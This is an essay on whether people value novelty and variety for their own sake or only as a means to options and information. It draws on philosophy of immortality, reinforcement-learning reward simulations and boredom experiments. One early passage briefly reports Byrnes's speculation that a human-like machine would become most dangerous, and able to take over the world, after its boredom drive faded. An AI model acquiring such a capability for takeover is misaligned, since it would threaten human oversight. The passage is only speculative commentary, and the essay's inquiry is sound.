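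Suppose a woman knows everything that could ever be useful to her, and a reliable guardian will protect her and everyone she loves from every danger, whatever she does. She can spend the next thousand years reliving the best evening of her life, forgetting it each time so that it always feels new. Or she can spend them on different evenings, each very slightly less pleasant than that one. She won't learn anything useful from the different evenings or be any safer.

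If she wanted variety only to learn useful things or to avoid catastrophes, she should choose the repeated evening. Sotala's explanation of why the loop seems so bad gives her no reason to refuse it, because the guardian already prevents catastrophes. Many people would still refuse, which would suggest that they want something from variety besides safety and information. But we can't learn from such a strange thought experiment how many would refuse, or why. Someone might refuse because she doesn't really believe in the guardian, just as some students worried that Nozick's machine would break down.

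Her memory loss matters because if she remembered the earlier evenings, she would get bored and stop enjoying them, so even someone who cared only about pleasure would want a change. The mind without boredom in *Value is Fragile* never suffers from the repetition either. We object to its future on our own account, looking at it from outside.

Everyday cases support the same conclusion. People do crosswords even though the answers are of no use to them, and they don't want to repeat yesterday's. A reader of detective stories would keep reading even if she learned that no plot would ever help her solve a real crime. Evolution may well have built such likings because learning was usually useful, but that would support only the origin claim.

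Byrnes thinks the brain treats boredom as a penalty in its own right, and he compares it to a fear of heights. Falling off a cliff would interfere with a person's plans, but he thinks we are born with the fear and would have it even if we grew up somewhere it was useless. Similarly, he argues that evolution gave us boredom because it was useful, but that each of us finds monotony unpleasant without first working out what harm it does. He admits that this isn't obviously true. The contributor he was arguing with thought that curiosity is partly innate and partly learned, and added that children seem to learn many of their fears, such as the fear of snakes, by watching other people.

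The same contributor thought a human-like machine that never got bored would be too ineffective to take over the world, and so wasn't worried about one. Byrnes expects nearly the opposite. If he wanted to make a human-like machine as capable as possible, he would give it boredom in its "childhood" and let the drive fade to nothing as it learned better ways to manage its exploration, so the machine would be most dangerous after it had stopped getting bored.

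If Byrnes is right, people don't dislike monotony only as a means. But a penalty in the brain isn't quite the same as a value. Pain is a penalty too, and most people would be glad to feel less of it. We can separate the two by imagining a safe pill that ends boredom. Someone who only disliked the feeling would be willing to take it and then watch the same film every night for a thousand years. But a person who refuses because she doesn't want to become someone who lives like that cares about variety itself.

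### People who are content with repetition

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people in general care about novelty in the way Yudkowsky describes. Commenting on *In Praise of Boredom*, he observed that quite a few people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money and status. When they do want something new, such as another car or a promotion, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

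Another reader replied that such lives vary more than they seem from a distance, and that the people who live them would find real video-game repetition unbearable. That seems likely. A salesman who uses the same pitch for thirty years still meets different customers, and his children grow up. The reader also suggested that people may value novelty mainly when they think about their lives as a whole, and much less from day to day.

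Hanson's remark is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that the novelty we want always has something to teach, but it doesn't help the reductive argument much. If people want a new car for status, they want it as a means to something other than learning or keeping out of ruts. A defender of the reductive argument would still have to show that people want status only for the options it brings.

People also evidently differ in how much novelty they need. One reader contrasted players who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with those who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and asked whether it would be fair to give both groups equal shares of a future's resources, since an ever-growing supply of novelty might use far more energy. The first group makes Yudkowsky's loop look somewhat less terrible, at least for them. But someone who enjoys the same racing game for years is usually trying to get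 better at it, and does other things between races.

Another reader mentioned eating strawberries every six months. They may never again be as good as the first time, but they don't seem to keep getting worse. There is nothing new to learn from them, so if boredom is simply a response to having nothing left to learn, it isn't obvious why interest in them should return. Defenders of the reduction can point to the changing slot machine. When things change, an option that has gone untried for a long time becomes worth trying again, and evolution might have built a brain that renews its interest automatically. This is a plausible account of how evolution could have shaped boredom, but the person eating the strawberries isn't checking whether they have changed.

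### Whether an endless life would be boring

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed boredom when he asked whether it would be good to live forever. His example was Elena Makropulos, an opera character who has been biologically 42 for 300 years. Mitchell-Yellin explains in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021) that Williams thought her trouble was boredom, because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

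Williams's argument depends on two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as wanting a good meal or a roof over your head, assume that you will be alive. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or fight for justice, can give you a reason to stay alive. He says you have reason to live on to some distant date only if the person alive then is still you and that person's life offers some hope for the categorical desires you have now. He concludes that an endless life eventually becomes meaningless, because if you keep the same character for long enough, those desires will stop motivating you, and if you acquire entirely new ones, the person who has them won't be you.

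Philosophers have attacked both halves of this dilemma. People's personalities change a great deal between youth and old age, yet we usually still consider them the same people. Derek Parfit argued that strict identity isn't what matters, and that a looser connection to a future person may be enough. Others, including John Martin Fischer, argue that some desires could keep a person going indefinitely, because their objects can never be fully attained or can be enjoyed again and again. Connie Rosati and August Gorman think that whether an immortal would get bored depends on that person's psychology, so Williams can't generalize from Elena Makropulos to everyone.

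Mitchell-Yellin sees a problem with the example itself. If Elena has lost all her categorical desires, then by Williams's own standard she is no longer the woman who had them, and that woman never became bored. If she still has them but they no longer move her, then having a desire isn't enough to make her identify with it, and something else must explain why she once did. He proposes looking at what people value. On his account, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving you reasons, and act to protect or promote it.

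On Mitchell-Yellin's view, then, the greatest threat to a meaningful endless life is that the things you value may disappear from the world, and repetition is a lesser threat. An immortal man might love the poetry of his native language above all else, and find after two thousand years that nobody else can read it. He has unlimited time to learn new languages, so he is in no danger of getting stuck, but he may still feel that what he was living for is gone.

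Williams and his critics disagree about whether boredom is inevitable, but neither side treats it as a warning that a person has stopped learning useful things. Elena Makropulos has more time than anyone else to pursue any goal she likes, but she has no goal that makes her want that time, and she can't get one by keeping her options open.

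## What experiments show about boredom and exploration

Psychologists have also studied boredom and exploration in the laboratory, and computer scientists have simulated creatures that differ only in what they find rewarding. The simulations mostly help test the origin claim, because they can show whether a dislike of repetition would have helped an animal survive. We need experiments on people and other animals to find out whether anyone wants novelty only for what it brings.

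### Whether animals learn to explore

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that animals are born with a few bodily drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and learn to want other things associated with satisfying them. For example, a dog that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opener has learned that food follows. If animals learn to explore in the same way, they do it because exploring has led them to food or safety in the past, and they want novelty only as a means to such things.

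Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain why most psychologists rejected this account of exploration. Rhesus monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that it pays. Learned associations also fade unless something renews them, so the dog would eventually ignore a tin opener that never produced food, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal without renewal.

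These findings are good evidence that exploring is a built-in drive, not a habit animals learn because it gets them fed. They don't show that animals want novelty they know to be useless, since a rat can't know that there is nothing worth having beyond the grid.

The findings could fit a single innate drive for options, if exploring is how that drive shows itself. But Singh and colleagues also mention observations that count against a single drive. Animals prefer some tastes to others from early infancy, and they still have favourite foods when they aren't hungry.

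### Searching for the best built-in reward

Singh and colleagues then asked which rewards evolution should build into an animal that has to learn for itself how to behave. For each candidate reward, they simulated many lives in varied surroundings and measured the average fitness. The best reward is

r* = the reward r that gives the highest average F(h)

Here *h* is the complete history of one simulated life, and F(h) is its fitness. One candidate rewards fitness itself. The winner can't do worse than that candidate, but they may be the same.

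In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

A bird rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms over its lifetime. It planned as if its current observations included everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random averaged 60.5 worms. The most successful bird averaged 408.7. It got a reward of 0.147 for eating a worm and a larger one for doing things it hadn't done recently in the same situation. The larger reward was 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*), where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. Repeating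 an action immediately therefore earned nothing, while repeating it after ten steps earned 0.89.

This bird finds exploring rewarding in itself, although it has that taste only because the taste leads to more worms. The experiment is only weak evidence about what evolution would produce, because Singh and colleagues chose the reward for neglected actions expecting it to help, and searched only for the best balance between it and the reward for eating.

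Their other experiment compared 54,000 possible rewards in a world with two boxes. Each closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the animal's 20,000-step life. The best reward made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than ordinary hunger (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so the animal played with the empty boxes and had already learned how to reach them when food appeared. Some other rewards made the animal keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it didn't stop to eat.

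### What happens when the limits are lifted

An extra drive can help an animal that can't work out what its fitness requires. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan. This time the bird could see the worm, and it never had to plan more than eight steps ahead to get a meal.

Suppose the bird can plan only three steps ahead and the worm is five steps away. If the bird gets a reward only for eating, no move looks better than any other, so it wanders at random. If it also gets a reward for doing things it hasn't done lately, it searches the corridors systematically and soon gets close enough to plan the rest of the way to the worm.

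The extra reward made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, because that bird acted at random whatever its rewards were. It helped most at intermediate planning depths, sometimes at least as much as two more steps of planning would have. It didn't help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, because rewarding only eating already led to the best possible behaviour.

Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again and let the bird plan without limit, but gave it no memory of where it had looked. With the extra reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. That is about 65 percent of the 0.1153 eaten by an ideal planner that kept track of the corridors it had already checked.

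They conjecture that, in general, the fewer limits an agent has, the less it gains from having goals other than its designer's. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels have similarly argued that wanting only descendants would work best for someone who fully understood the world. This fits the explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* of why evolution gave us many drives instead.

The drive would remain even if the limits that justified it were removed. If the bird with the extra reward suddenly became a perfect planner, it would plan for both of its rewards, and might pass up a worm to do something it hadn't done for a while. Its designer would consider this a mistake, but the bird would have no reason to agree. Similarly, a person with nothing useful left to learn could still want variety.

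Programmers can add rewards that speed up a program's learning without changing which behaviour is best, and these rewards lose their influence as the program learns. Singh and colleagues point out that psychologists think of an animal's drive to explore differently, as lasting as long as drives like hunger.

These worlds are all tiny, so the researchers could search the possible rewards by brute force. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) derived an algorithm for learning extra rewards in larger programs, such as ones that play Atari games. Other researchers have looked for built-in rewards that would suit any environment. According to the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the existing ones each fail in characteristic ways, though some could make up for each other's weaknesses. If so, an animal may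 do better with several such drives than with one.

### Rewards that fade with habit

People get used to good things and compare what they have with what they would like to have. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these tendencies could help a simple agent that learns by trial and error to find food in a grid. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of three parts:

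reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − aspiration)

Here *r* is 1 for food, −1 for poison and 0 for anything else. *Q* is the agent's current estimate of how good its action is, so the second part shrinks as the agent gets used to the food. The third part compares *r* with a fixed aspiration level. With an aspiration of 0.9, food gives the agent 0.1 and an empty square gives it −0.9.

The table shows the average total of *r* over a lifetime, which measures how well the agents really did. Each figure is for the best version of that kind of agent.

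| World | Food only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay with the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Finding food sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agent dissatisfied with the empty squares it had visited, so it tried new ones. Habituation was most useful when the food moved. Dubey and colleagues illustrate why with a row of four squares, an aspiration of 0.95 and a discount rate of 0.99. An agent with only the ordinary reward for food comes to value the food square at 100, because it expects to stay there and keep eating. Adding comparison lowers that value to 5, and adding habituation as well lowers it to 1.04.

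Now suppose the food disappears and each agent revises its estimate as fast as the learning rule allows. After one empty visit, the first agent lowers its estimate from 100 to 99, the second from 5 to 4, and the third from 1.04 to about −1. The third agent therefore has good reason to look elsewhere at once.

But dissatisfaction can also do harm. In a larger grid where food was harder to find, eating sent the agent back to the start. An agent with comparison alone visited the starting squares so often, and found them so disappointing, that it began to avoid the food so it wouldn't be sent back. From the square beside the food, the agent took three steps to reach the food instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this. The best aspiration level also varied widely, from 0.9 in the first world in the table to 0.05 in the second.

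These results support the origin claim for habituation and comparison, at least in creatures that learn as simply as these agents do. Sorg's birds suggest that a creature that could plan might need habituation and comparison less. Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's own reward as a very simple model of its happiness, and on that measure the agents that found the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. The results therefore don't suggest that such dissatisfaction is good for the creature.

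### Students who leave an easy game

In *Same Same but Different*, Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli say that boredom occurs when rewards no longer differ from what a person expects, and that it may have evolved to drive exploration. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016), Geana, Wilson and colleagues tested the link between boredom and exploration in three experiments with Princeton students.

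In the first, 25 students predicted numbers between 0 and 100 and got more points for closer guesses. In some games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average that the students could learn. In others, every number was equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In a third kind of game, the screen showed each number before the student had to predict it.

The students found the games that gave the answers away most boring, even though they could score perfectly, and the games with a learnable average least boring. They also got more bored the longer they played. These ratings fit the idea that people get bored when they have nothing left to learn, but not perfectly. The random games offered nothing to learn either, yet the students found them less boring than the games that gave the answers away. Perhaps the students took a while to realize that the numbers were random.

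The second experiment let students leave a game whenever they liked. Each game could last up to 100 rounds, and the next was equally likely to be any of the three kinds. Students could earn up to $7 extra for doing well, so a student who wanted only money should have stayed in any game that showed the answers. No student stayed in any game to the end. The students spent the most time in the games with a learnable average, and they left the perfectly predictable ones early even though leaving lowered their scores.

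Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people will give up rewards for useless novelty. Geana and colleagues note that playing more games might have taught the students to recognize the random ones sooner, which would have earned them points later. They also suggest that people may have a general bias towards exploring because it is usually useful in ordinary life. If the bias operates even where exploring isn't useful, people don't want novelty only as a means. But the students may just have wanted to escape an unpleasant feeling, and a few cents may not have been enough to keep them in a dull game. In a better test, researchers would tell people in advance that a new experience will teach them nothing useful, and then measure how much they would give up for it.

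The second experiment's sample size is also unclear, because the report says that 20 students took part but one of its statistical tests implies 24.

In the third experiment, 40 students chose between two simulated slot machines for 20 minutes. Each student knew from the start whether they would next watch an interesting video, count the words in an article about mathematical typography, or play another game. Students who expected the video found the slot machines more boring than did students who expected to count words, although both groups played the same game and couldn't leave it early.

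Students who were more bored also chose the less familiar machine more often, but only in games that gave them several choices. Learning about the machines could not make the video come sooner, so the video shouldn't have affected boredom if boredom accurately estimated how useful it was to explore the current game. The result fits better with boredom being a rough signal that responds to attractive alternatives even when they are out of reach.

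### Boredom as the value of looking elsewhere

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. An opportunity cost is the value of what you give up by doing one thing instead of another. They propose that boredom signals the value of exploring the outside world, while mental fatigue signals the value of resting so the brain can go over past experience and improve later decisions. On this view, an easy, repetitive task is boring because there is little left to learn from it, and a difficult task is tiring because there is a lot to work out.

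In the model, an action is worth its expected reward plus the value of the information it provides. That second value is

value of information = gain × need

Gain is how much better your choices would be if you knew the result, and need is how often you expect to face the same choice again, with later occasions counting for less. Trying a new bakery near your office is therefore more valuable than trying one at the airport on the last day of a holiday, even if you would learn just as much about the bread.

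The model explains why a task can become more boring without changing. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1. A second machine starts out paying 0, and its payment rises or falls by 1, with equal probability, each time you pull the first. After 100 pulls, the second machine still pays 0 on average, but there is a 46 percent chance that it pays more than the first. The first machine still pays 1, but you have become less certain about what the second one pays.

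Calculating the value of information exactly is usually too difficult, so Agrawal and colleagues expect the brain to approximate it. One rule from computer science adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / nᵢ) to each option, where *n* is the total number of choices so far and *nᵢ* is the number of times that option was chosen. After 1,000 choices, an option tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.18, and one tried 900 times gets 0.12. The bonus does not depend on whether the information would be useful. A creature that followed this rule would keep returning to neglected options even after finding out that it could learn nothing from them, whereas the shopper gave up on the supermarket when she heard about the earthquake.

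Even if the model is right, it doesn't reduce human motives to exploration, because its expected reward comes from whatever the person already values. Agrawal and colleagues say that models of this kind generally don't explain where those values come from. They also cite evidence that people find the same task less boring if doing it well earns money for charity. The donation gives people a reason to care about doing the task without giving them anything more to learn from it.

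Agrawal and colleagues support the model with simulations and earlier experiments, but they mention one result that it didn't predict. In a 2019 study by Marina Milyavskaya and colleagues, a task meant to bore people increased their reported fatigue more than a task meant to require effort. The scale ran from "fatigued" to "energized", and people may not have considered these opposites. Alternatively, their minds may have wandered during the boring task, which may have tired them. But if people can't reliably tell boredom from fatigue, their reports of boredom are a poor test of a theory that depends on the difference.

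## How much of human motivation the pursuit of options explains

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no wine to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to show that people can make this judgment without imagining their future lives with and without one. Nearly everyone would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues think that in each case people prefer the situation that leaves them better prepared for what comes next.

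According to the behavioral empowerment hypothesis, animals and people have evolved to act, when they have nothing particular to do, as though they wanted as much empowerment (influence over what they will later sense) as possible. Natural selection gives too little feedback for evolution to fit an animal's behaviour to every situation separately. A general preference for influence would help in many situations, and would still help if the animal's descendants grew longer legs or better eyes.

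Salge and colleagues don't propose a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which organisms calculate their empowerment, and they say the research so far isn't conclusive even for the weaker version. The hypothesis also applies only to organisms without a specific goal. It might describe someone with a free afternoon and no plans, but not someone who is hungry or whose child is missing.

### Cannell's larger claim

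Cannell, who thinks humans have few innate drives, went much further in 2022 and argued that the desires for power, knowledge, status and self-actualization all come from empowerment, as do curiosity and even fun. He argues that a baby's brain can't plan for children it may have thirty years later. But almost any distant goal is easier to reach with more power, so evolution could have given people a drive for power instead. The main exceptions he allows are sexual attraction and the love, empathy and altruism that tie people to their families and allies.

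Byrnes pointed out that this could mean two things. Perhaps people are born wanting empowerment, and learn that status helps them get it. Or perhaps they are born wanting status, because status usually gave their ancestors more power. The first is a version of the psychological claim, and implies that people don't want status or fun for its own sake. The second is only the origin claim.

Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second, though he thought people also learn very quickly how useful things like money are. But in a later exchange he argued that the desire for status isn't innate at all. Whether his claim counts against complexity of value therefore depends on the motive in question.

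### Curiosity

Cannell explains curiosity as a means to empowerment. An agent that can't yet predict what its actions will do can't tell which situations would give it more control, so it has to explore first.

Salge and colleagues instead regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because they say it isn't designed to make an agent explore. An agent that already has a lot of influence where it is will be satisfied there, even if it knows little about the rest of the world.

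Seeking novelty and seeking control can also conflict. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent that seeks novelty gets distracted by random events it can't control. Agents that seek only control often treat their picture of the world as fixed and neglect how exploring could change it.

People are curious about many things they can't influence, as when a child learns the names of dinosaurs or an astronomer studies the early universe. Such knowledge is occasionally useful, which may be why evolution made people curious in general, but the child doesn't learn the names in order to use them later. Even Cannell's account of the infant brain begins with at least two drives, since he grants that the brain's interest in information is innate and distinct from its interest in options, though he thinks the two are closely connected.

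### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which describes three needs. Roughly, people need to feel effective (competence), to act in ways they themselves endorse (autonomy), and to feel connected to others (relatedness). Sotala suggested that each of these needs might be a way of keeping goals within reach.

His suggestion works best for competence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when their empowerment was high. But poor controls would also frustrate someone who only wanted to do the task well.

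More recent experiments have tested what kind of control people look for. A dimmer gives you more empowerment than an ordinary light switch, because you can choose among many levels of brightness. A dial that set the brightness at random would give you less than the switch, despite the variety. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports that both children and adults are sensitive to controllability and variability when they intervene in a system to see what happens. That fits a desire for empowerment, but it also fits a desire to understand the system, since a device with many settings that work reliably is good to learn from.

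Competence also seems to involve more than control over results. Suppose a device could play any piano piece exactly as you imagined it. It would give you far more control over the sound than your own fingers do, but most people learning the piano wouldn't accept it as a substitute for playing.

Autonomy is further from empowerment, because it concerns whether people endorse what they do rather than how many options they have. A woman who gladly enters a convent gives up most of her options but may be acting more autonomously than ever. A man who despises his job may have little autonomy even if he can do the job in ten different ways.

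Relatedness brings people options, since friends help each other. Simulations suggest that empowerment can also produce groups. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended the measure to several agents and tried it on a pair joined by a tendon and on a simulated flock. In both cases the agents organized themselves in characteristic ways. This supports the idea that group living could have begun without any desire for company. But because the simulated agents had no such desire, the results can't show whether people who seek company today want only what it brings.

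Friendship is the clearest case of a motive that the pursuit of options doesn't explain. A woman who spends her evenings with a dying friend gains no options by doing so. Cannell would probably explain her behaviour by love or empathy, which he already counts among the exceptions.

### Anger, heights and river views

Byrnes uses anger to show how people can increase their power without knowing why. If a man is quick to take revenge, his neighbours learn not to cross him. But he may simply have a bad temper and never have thought about deterrence. People also get angry with printers, which can't learn to respect them, and they envy characters in novels.

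Similarly, a visitor who fears heights may tremble on the glass floor of a tower even though she is certain that the glass will hold. Walking across it wouldn't reduce her options, so a desire to keep them can't explain her fear. The reduction does explain why such a fear would have helped her ancestors, who had no glass to stop them from falling.

People's taste in landscapes is harder to explain. Young children from different countries strongly preferred savannas with trees when researchers showed them landscape photographs. Adults surveyed in many countries liked pictures with water, trees and large animals. Some evolutionary psychologists think people like these scenes because they resemble places where our ancestors could live well. Critics reply that Western calendars may have spread this taste around the world.

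Byrnes suspects that people have a crude innate preference for views of good habitats. He thinks a primitive part of the brain performs some simple calculation on what the eyes see, which tends to give a pleasant result for good habitats even though it can't recognize a tree. Cannell thinks people like such views for the information they provide. They argued about the case of someone who has looked out of a window at the same river for three years. Byrnes said the person could learn almost nothing more from the view. Cannell replied that the light and weather keep changing, and that a river suggests you could go out and explore.

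Byrnes admits that neither theory makes sharp predictions about which pictures people will hang on their walls. A better test might ask people who can't go outside to choose between a view of a familiar river and an equally changeable view of a car park. If they still preferred the river, neither the chance to explore nor the supply of information would explain the preference well.

### Sex and children

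Cannell concedes that evolution needed a separate drive for sex, because creatures that wanted only power would never mate. Genes can't contain a full concept of an attractive person, so he suggests they could produce this drive by building a crude detector for human shapes and symmetry. When the brain later learns a richer concept of a person, the detector and the concept respond to the same things, so the brain can attach the drive to the concept.

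Byrnes thinks this is broadly right. But if genes can attach a drive to something as complicated as a potential mate, they could presumably do the same for a rival, a friend or a crying baby. So the explanation weakens one reason to expect few drives, which is that genes would have trouble specifying anything more complicated than a general desire for options.

Cannell once said that nearly all values that depart from empowerment concern sex. Byrnes called this an overstatement, since people also raise children. Cannell replied that children tend to be on their parents' side and can help them live longer. Some parents do have children partly for this reason. But a couple with a newborn lose sleep, money and free time, and wouldn't exchange the baby for a generous pension and a reliable nurse, even though these could also support them in old age.

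The exceptions are few, but sex, family and love make up much of most people's lives. Even if everything else people value reduced to empowerment, someone describing human values would still have to explain what people want from these three.

### Whether a baby can want options

Byrnes objects that infants can't work out what will empower them. Whether an action increases your options depends on where you will be later. Lock picks may be useful in a city, but they are only extra weight on a mountain, and they could get you arrested if the police search you. A newborn can't guess its later circumstances the way an adult can. Yet baby bats constantly flap their wings, while baby humans practise grasping. Flapping is no immediate use to a newborn of either species, so the bat can't have learned from the results that flapping leads to flight.

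Cannell replied that the baby doesn't need to know any of this. He thinks an infant's brain learns by trying to predict what will happen next, and chooses actions for the information and options they bring. Simulated agents that maximize their options can learn to balance a pole or walk on two legs without a separate drive for each skill. Such an agent would learn to flap in a bat's body and would flail its short arms in a human baby's. He added that the bat might have a built-in tendency to flap, which learning improves.

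Byrnes agrees that a general drive could eventually teach an animal to walk. But newborn humans make stepping movements long before they can stand, so general learning can't be the whole explanation. He also expects that an animal would learn faster and more reliably with extra rewards for a few skills that suit its body, much as the simulated birds found more worms when given an extra reward for neglected actions. Evolution would then have favored such rewards.

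They also disagreed about play. Cannell had watched a young dog and cat invent a game in which the dog chased the cat and tried to pin it down. He thought the cat ran away because it had learned that being pinned left it with few options. Byrnes replied that this might explain why the cat runs once the game has started, but not why either animal starts the game when it could be asleep. Practice at fighting may not help an animal until it grows up, and animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight.

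Physical evidence also supports an innate basis for play. Rats without a cortex, the part of the brain that does much of a mammal's learning, still play with each other. Human laughter and the bow dogs use to invite each other to play also seem to be innate. Cannell accepted that instinct accounts for some of the skill in play-fighting, but he thought animals learned much of it. Byrnes better explains why animals start play-fighting.

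Byrnes is willing to call the whole set of innate drives an approximation to a desire for empowerment, but he doesn't think this tells us much. One could equally call fear of heights an approximation to a desire for descendants, or say that it stops people from falling off cliffs. None of these descriptions explains how the brain recognizes a dangerous height or why a glass floor causes the same fear.

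Cannell considers approximation normal because nearly everything an intelligent system computes is approximate. That is a fair defence of the origin claim, but to find out what someone wants, we have to look at where the approximation fails. The visitor to the tower avoids the glass floor even though she would lose no options by stepping onto it, so she wants to avoid the height itself.

### Whether people are born wanting status

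The disagreement about status is harder to resolve. Babies can't control their own limbs at first. Cannell thinks they learn to because their brains try to control whatever hidden facts determine what they can do. These facts include the position of an arm and a parent's opinion of the baby. The learning process doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of fact, so as children find out how much depends on their parents' opinions, they try to influence those opinions. A desire for status would then develop without a gene specifically for it.

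Byrnes replied that some people care much more about status than others. He is fairly sure the difference depends partly on genes and not much on family upbringing or intelligence. He wouldn't expect this pattern if people cared about status only because they had learned how useful it was. Cannell answered that genes might set how strongly a brain weighs information against options. A child whose brain gave more weight to information might be fascinated by the world and indifferent to popularity.

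His answer suggests a test. If status-seeking comes from a general desire for options, then genes that make people care more about status should usually make them care more about money, skills and freedom too. If people have a separate drive for status, they could inherit a strong desire for it but little interest in the rest.

Researchers could also look for status-seeking in children too young to have learned that it's useful, or for a region deep in the brain where stimulation makes people feel important. Byrnes doesn't know of one. He also gives weight to cases where a usually useful behaviour is useless. Some people, for instance, care a great deal about what others will think of them after they die, when a good reputation can't give them any options. But he admits that such cases aren't conclusive, since people might learn that a good reputation is useful without learning the exceptions.

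People may want status for its own sake whether Byrnes or Cannell is right. If Cannell is right, the innate part of human values is simpler than Byrnes thinks, but an adult's learned desire for status can still outlast its usefulness, as an attachment to a friend can. Cannell says this desire works below awareness, as part of how the brain values things.

### A game about making things

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for a desire for options in players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players begin with water, fire, earth and air, and try to make new items by combining two at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, and life and clay make a human. The game has 720 items, but only about 1.3 percent of the possible combinations make anything. Players get no reward except the items.

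In this study, an item's empowerment is the number of other items it can help make. A human can help make 83, including love and a ninja, while an alien can help make only a UFO. Players don't know these numbers in advance, but they can guess that a human will be more useful than an alien. To imitate such guesses, Brändle and colleagues trained neural networks to predict which combinations would work and what they would make.

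They then analysed about 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players, comparing each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Players tended to choose combinations likely to produce an empowering item, and items they hadn't used much. In the statistical model, the first tendency had a weight of 0.38 and the second 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing if their recent discoveries could lead to many others.

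The researchers found much the same in a smaller version of the game with 97 paid participants, where empowerment had a weight of 0.30. Another 98 people played a version with the same combinations but with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, and they showed no preference for empowering items. People apparently need to understand what things are to tell which ones will open up possibilities.

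A player who only wants the next attempt to succeed will often make the same choices as one who wants options, because a combination that makes nothing can't lead to anything else. Brändle and colleagues therefore also compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, which gave empowerment a weight of 0.08. They calculated this from the game's true combinations instead of the networks' guesses, so it isn't strictly comparable with 0.38. A second check, which allowed for each combination's chance of success, gave 0.12. With so many players, neither result is likely to be due to chance. Options therefore seem to matter to players, but much of the original effect may have come from wanting to make something new on the next try.

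### Which built-in goals resemble human play

Cannell also cites *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) as evidence that empowerment and related goals explain human behaviour better than points do, even in games that keep score. The researchers recorded artificial agents playing *Minecraft* and three Atari games. They measured each agent's similarity to human players by how many of the same screens both reached, after shrinking each screen to a grid of 64 squares. They then calculated how well several goals predicted this similarity, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

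| Goal | Correlation with similarity to people | Correlation with the game's score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing many different screens | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Learning how the game works | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Scoring points | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Novelty and learning predicted similarity to people better than the score did, but empowerment did very slightly worse than the score. Cannell's claim therefore holds for the first two goals but not for empowerment. Matusch and colleagues correctly report that all three built-in goals correlate more with similarity to people than with the score, but for empowerment this means only that its correlation with similarity to people (0.66) is higher than its correlation with the score (0.41).

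The figure for empowerment may also be too high. One agent did nothing, so it had no empowerment and almost no similarity to people, which raises the correlation between the two. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, that correlation is 0.44 with the idle agent and about −0.7 without it, calculated from the published figures. The correlation between similarity to people and seeing many different screens is still about 0.6 without the idle agent. Only six agents remain, so the negative correlation doesn't show that empowerment makes play less human, but it does show how much the result can depend on one agent.

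However, Matusch and colleagues measured how much an agent used its options, rather than how many it had, and they looked only one step ahead. A chess player who keeps her queen safe for twenty moves has many options throughout, but she would score poorly if she kept making the same few moves. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the idea that people like to keep options open.

Other research on people and artificial agents found that people who did better at a game also tended to see more variety and have more empowerment. Variety increased quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Variety may therefore be a better guide early in exploration, and empowerment a better one later. But this research concerns what helps people do well, which may not be what they want.

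### What players want from their options

An item in *Little Alchemy 2* is useful only for making other items. A player who wanted to complete the collection would therefore prefer a human to an alien, without wanting options for their own sake. Brändle and colleagues mention that players might instead set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell or chicken soup. Such players would also seek useful items, though they might take different routes.

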